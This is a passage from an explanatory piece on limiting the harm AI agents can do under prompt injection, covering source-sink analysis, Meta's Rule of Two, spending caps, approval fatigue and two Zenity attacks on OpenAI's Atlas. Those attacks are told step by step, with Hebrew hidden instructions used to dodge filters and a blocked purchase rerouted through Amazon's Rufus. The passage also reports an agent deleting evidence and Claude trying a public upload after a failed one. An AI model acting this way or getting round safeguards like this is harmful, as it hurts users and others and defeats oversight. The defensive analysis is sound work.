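OpenAI combines the comparison with source-sink analysis, an older method from software security. An attack needs both a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the restructuring example, the source is the email and the sink is the agent's ability to send data to an outside address. If the source has to stay open, the designer can still limit the sink.

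One of OpenAI's limits on a sink is Safe Url, which covers web addresses. A website can record the full address that a visitor requests, so a hostile page can try to make the agent load an address containing the user's private data. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), a separate crawler with no access to anyone's conversations keeps an index of addresses that are already public. The agent can load an indexed address automatically, since such an address is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. If the address isn't in the index, the software either tells the agent to try something else or shows the user a warning.

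OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites, partly because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere. It also worried that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

Safe Url is meant to stop data from leaking through the address, but it doesn't make the page trustworthy. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests also keeping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. It cautions that a limited leak would still be possible, since the choice of which public pages to open can carry a little information. The post also warns that some OpenAI developers might not know about the protection and could build products without it.

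### Rules against dangerous combinations

A well-known rule extends this reasoning from a single sink to the whole agent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises never combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and any means of external communication that could carry the data to a thief. Almost anything counts as external communication, including loading an image or giving the user a link to click.

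Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means making a lasting change, such as deleting a file or placing an order. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions.

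An email agent that reads strangers' messages, searches the mailbox and sends replies breaks both rules. Meta suggests several ways to fix such an agent. It could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment without real data, which removes B, but then it couldn't handle anyone's real email. It could also send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which Meta counts as removing C.

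A list of trusted recipients would stop a thief from having the mailbox forwarded to a new address. It wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter that OpenAI's automated attacker got an agent to send to the user's chief executive, because most people would put their chief executive on the list.

The shopping agent shows how the rules differ. It reads strangers' reviews and communicates externally whenever it opens a page. But if the payment software holds the card number and delivery address and never passes them to the model, a thief has little to steal. The agent then avoids the trifecta, but a hostile review can still make it buy the wrong shoes. Under Meta's rule, the ability to charge a card counts as access to a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and someone has to approve each purchase. Neither rule depends on how much money the agent can spend, so the result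 is the same for an agent with a $200 card and one with a $5 million bank account.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule for covering more than data theft but objected to a diagram that labeled the pairing of A and C "safe." An agent with no access to private data can still do damage if strangers can influence what it changes. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can act freely only in places like a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk." Ayzenberg's reading addresses the objection for harm to the user but not for harm to other people. For example, an agent could post a false contamination warning about a seller without access to anything sensitive belonging to its user.

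A hostile note saved in the agent's memory can also get around a rule that applies to one session at a time, so the designer has to treat that memory as an untrusted input.

### Spending limits

A card limit enforced by software gives much stronger protection than a prompt telling the model to spend no more than $50, because a hostile page might cause the model to ignore the instruction.

Suppose the operator lowers the card limit from $200 to $50 per task, and 20,000 agents read one hostile listing. The seller can still take

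20,000 × $50 = $1 million

No user loses more than $50. But wording that fools one agent may fool them all, so total losses could reach the limit per task times the number of exposures. The operator can't lower the limit much further without stopping the agent from buying shoes.

Total payments therefore need limits too. A monthly limit of $100 per user prevents an attacker from taking $50 from the same person every day, but 20,000 users could still lose a total of $2 million a month. A limit per seller works better against a single listing. If the payment software holds back anything above $5,000 a day for a seller with no track record, the listing brings in $5,000 on its first day instead of $1 million.

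The attacker could then open 100 seller accounts and collect $500,000. A combined limit on all new sellers, say $50,000 a day, would still apply if the attacker opened more accounts. If the operator needs three days to notice the fraud, new sellers can take at most $150,000, no matter how many agents they fool.

The limit will delay honest new sellers' payments on busy days, and a rival could use up the day's allowance on purpose. A thief using an established seller's stolen account would escape this limit, so established sellers need their own, presumably a higher one.

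### Actions that someone can undo

Delays give people time to reverse a mistake. A mail server can hold outgoing messages for half an hour, a storage service can keep deleted files for 30 days, and a marketplace can hold the seller's money until the buyer's order arrives. Software outside the model enforces these delays, provided the agent doesn't have permission to skip them or permanently erase the files.

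The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If users catch and reverse 80% of wrong purchases, the average loss from a successful attack falls from $200 to $40. But attackers will favor the purchases that users are least likely to question, so the guaranteed limit on the loss is still $200. Attackers can also remove the evidence. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) includes an experimental scenario in which a hijacked email agent sends out private information and then deletes the message.

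Nobody can reverse a disclosure once someone has read it, so a limit meant to prevent leaks has to apply before the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an example with no attacker involved. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode's action classifier blocked the attempt.

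### Browsing without the user's accounts

An agent that isn't logged in to the user's accounts can't misuse them. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, described a "logged out mode" in which the agent works without the user's credentials. The browser enforces this restriction regardless of what the model has read. Meta similarly recommends that research agents use a sandboxed browser with no saved sessions.

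The shopping agent could search and compare shoes while logged out, then pass one product to a separate checkout program that holds the card and address. A fake review could still influence the choice, but it couldn't redirect the delivery or get into the user's email. An email agent can't work while logged out because it needs access to the user's account.

When a task requires logging in, Stuckey recommends narrow requests on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. That leaves the security decision to the user, which Willison considers an unfair burden. Atlas also had a Watch Mode, meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user moved away from the tab. Willison tried it on GitHub and an online bank just after launch, and the agent kept working both times. Even a working version can only check that the tab is open, and the user may not be looking at it.

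### Asking the user first

Software can force an agent to stop before each purchase, but a person must then judge correctly whether to approve it. People get used to the prompts and start approving them without looking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both call this approval fatigue a core weakness.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a careful reader would approve most of them too. To test a harmful one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

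The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But other researchers have found the same weakness. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

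| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

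The extra information seems to have helped, but also to have caused some wrong refusals. Organizing it around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance.

Some of these requests looked harmless individually. In one example, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hostile note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and a few steps later it asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that describes only this step gives the user no reason to refuse. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from, much as CaMeL and FIDES do. When they let it block actions automatically, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

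Their volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, probably because reviewing requests was their whole task and half the requests were unsafe. Real users are busy with other work. Li and colleagues gave 303 people ordinary jobs to do with a compromised agent, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Participants spotted 8.6% of the attacks with a single notice at the start, 20% with a reminder beside every reply, and 25% with an alert that interrupted their work.

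Many people bypass permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examines. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, approving a command to run a setup script authorizes whatever the script contains.

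Confirmations can still be worth having. If hostile pages cost $1.00 per task, as in the earlier example, users who catch 13.6% of wrong purchases lower that to 86 cents, and users who catch 75.8%, as with the best prompt in the table, lower it to 24 cents. Saving 76 cents in 33 seconds is equivalent to earning about $82 an hour. But when only one purchase in 200 is fraudulent, users will probably catch a smaller share, and an attacker can still take up to the full card limit from someone who clicks "yes".

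People seem to engage more with questions about whole plans than with requests to approve single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about how to do the work, not whether it is safe, but the difference suggests that an agent should ask rarely and about whole outcomes.

Auto mode reviews actions much better than a tired user does, but it is a trained classifier, not a fixed limit. After Anthropic strengthened it against attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it still missed 7% of them. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

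### Two attacks on Atlas

Attacks on AI browsers presented by the security company Zenity in August 2026 show where several of these limits fail. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026) reports that the researchers found more than 20 flaws in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. They considered Atlas the best protected of the products they tested.

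In the first attack, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. The sign-up page had hidden instructions to open the user's logged-in WhatsApp account and send every contact the same message. The researchers wrote the instructions in Hebrew because they knew the safety tools supported only English, and they told the agent it was using a test version of WhatsApp with fake users. Atlas messaged the contacts one by one, inviting each to sign up for the newsletter too.

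The second attack used a logged-in Amazon account. Atlas added a new delivery address and put a tablet in the cart, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from pressing the final purchase button. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* explains that Rufus, which nobody had hacked, was responding to what looked like a genuine request from the customer.

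Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January. OpenAI said it had deployed an update earlier in the year "to address the issue and strengthen protections in Atlas," and that the protections extended to the browser features of its new ChatGPT app. It retired Atlas on August 9. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes the findings as unpatched and says there is no easy fix, because the attacks exploit the agent's basic ability to read one site and act on another. Both accounts could be right if the update stops the attacks Zenity demonstrated but leaves that ability in place.

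The WhatsApp attack cost the user no money, so a spending limit would never have triggered. A list of trusted recipients wouldn't have helped either, since the victims were the user's own contacts. Logged-out browsing or a low enough limit on the number of messages would have prevented it. Suppose each user has 200 contacts, and 1% of recipients pass the message to an agent with the same weakness. Each hijacked account then leads to two more, and after ten rounds about 2,000 accounts have sent 400,000 messages. If software limited an agent to messaging 20 people per task, each hijacked account would lead to 0.2 more on average, and the attack would die out after one or two accounts.

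The Amazon attack succeeded because OpenAI's safeguard covered only one of the ways to buy the tablet. Zenity's researchers recommend fixed barriers that don't rely on an AI model's judgment, but a fixed block on the purchase button would have failed in the same way. The barrier has to be at a point that every order passes through. For example, Amazon could require a code from the customer's phone before shipping to a new address. That requirement, like a spending limit on the card, would apply whether Rufus or Atlas placed the order.
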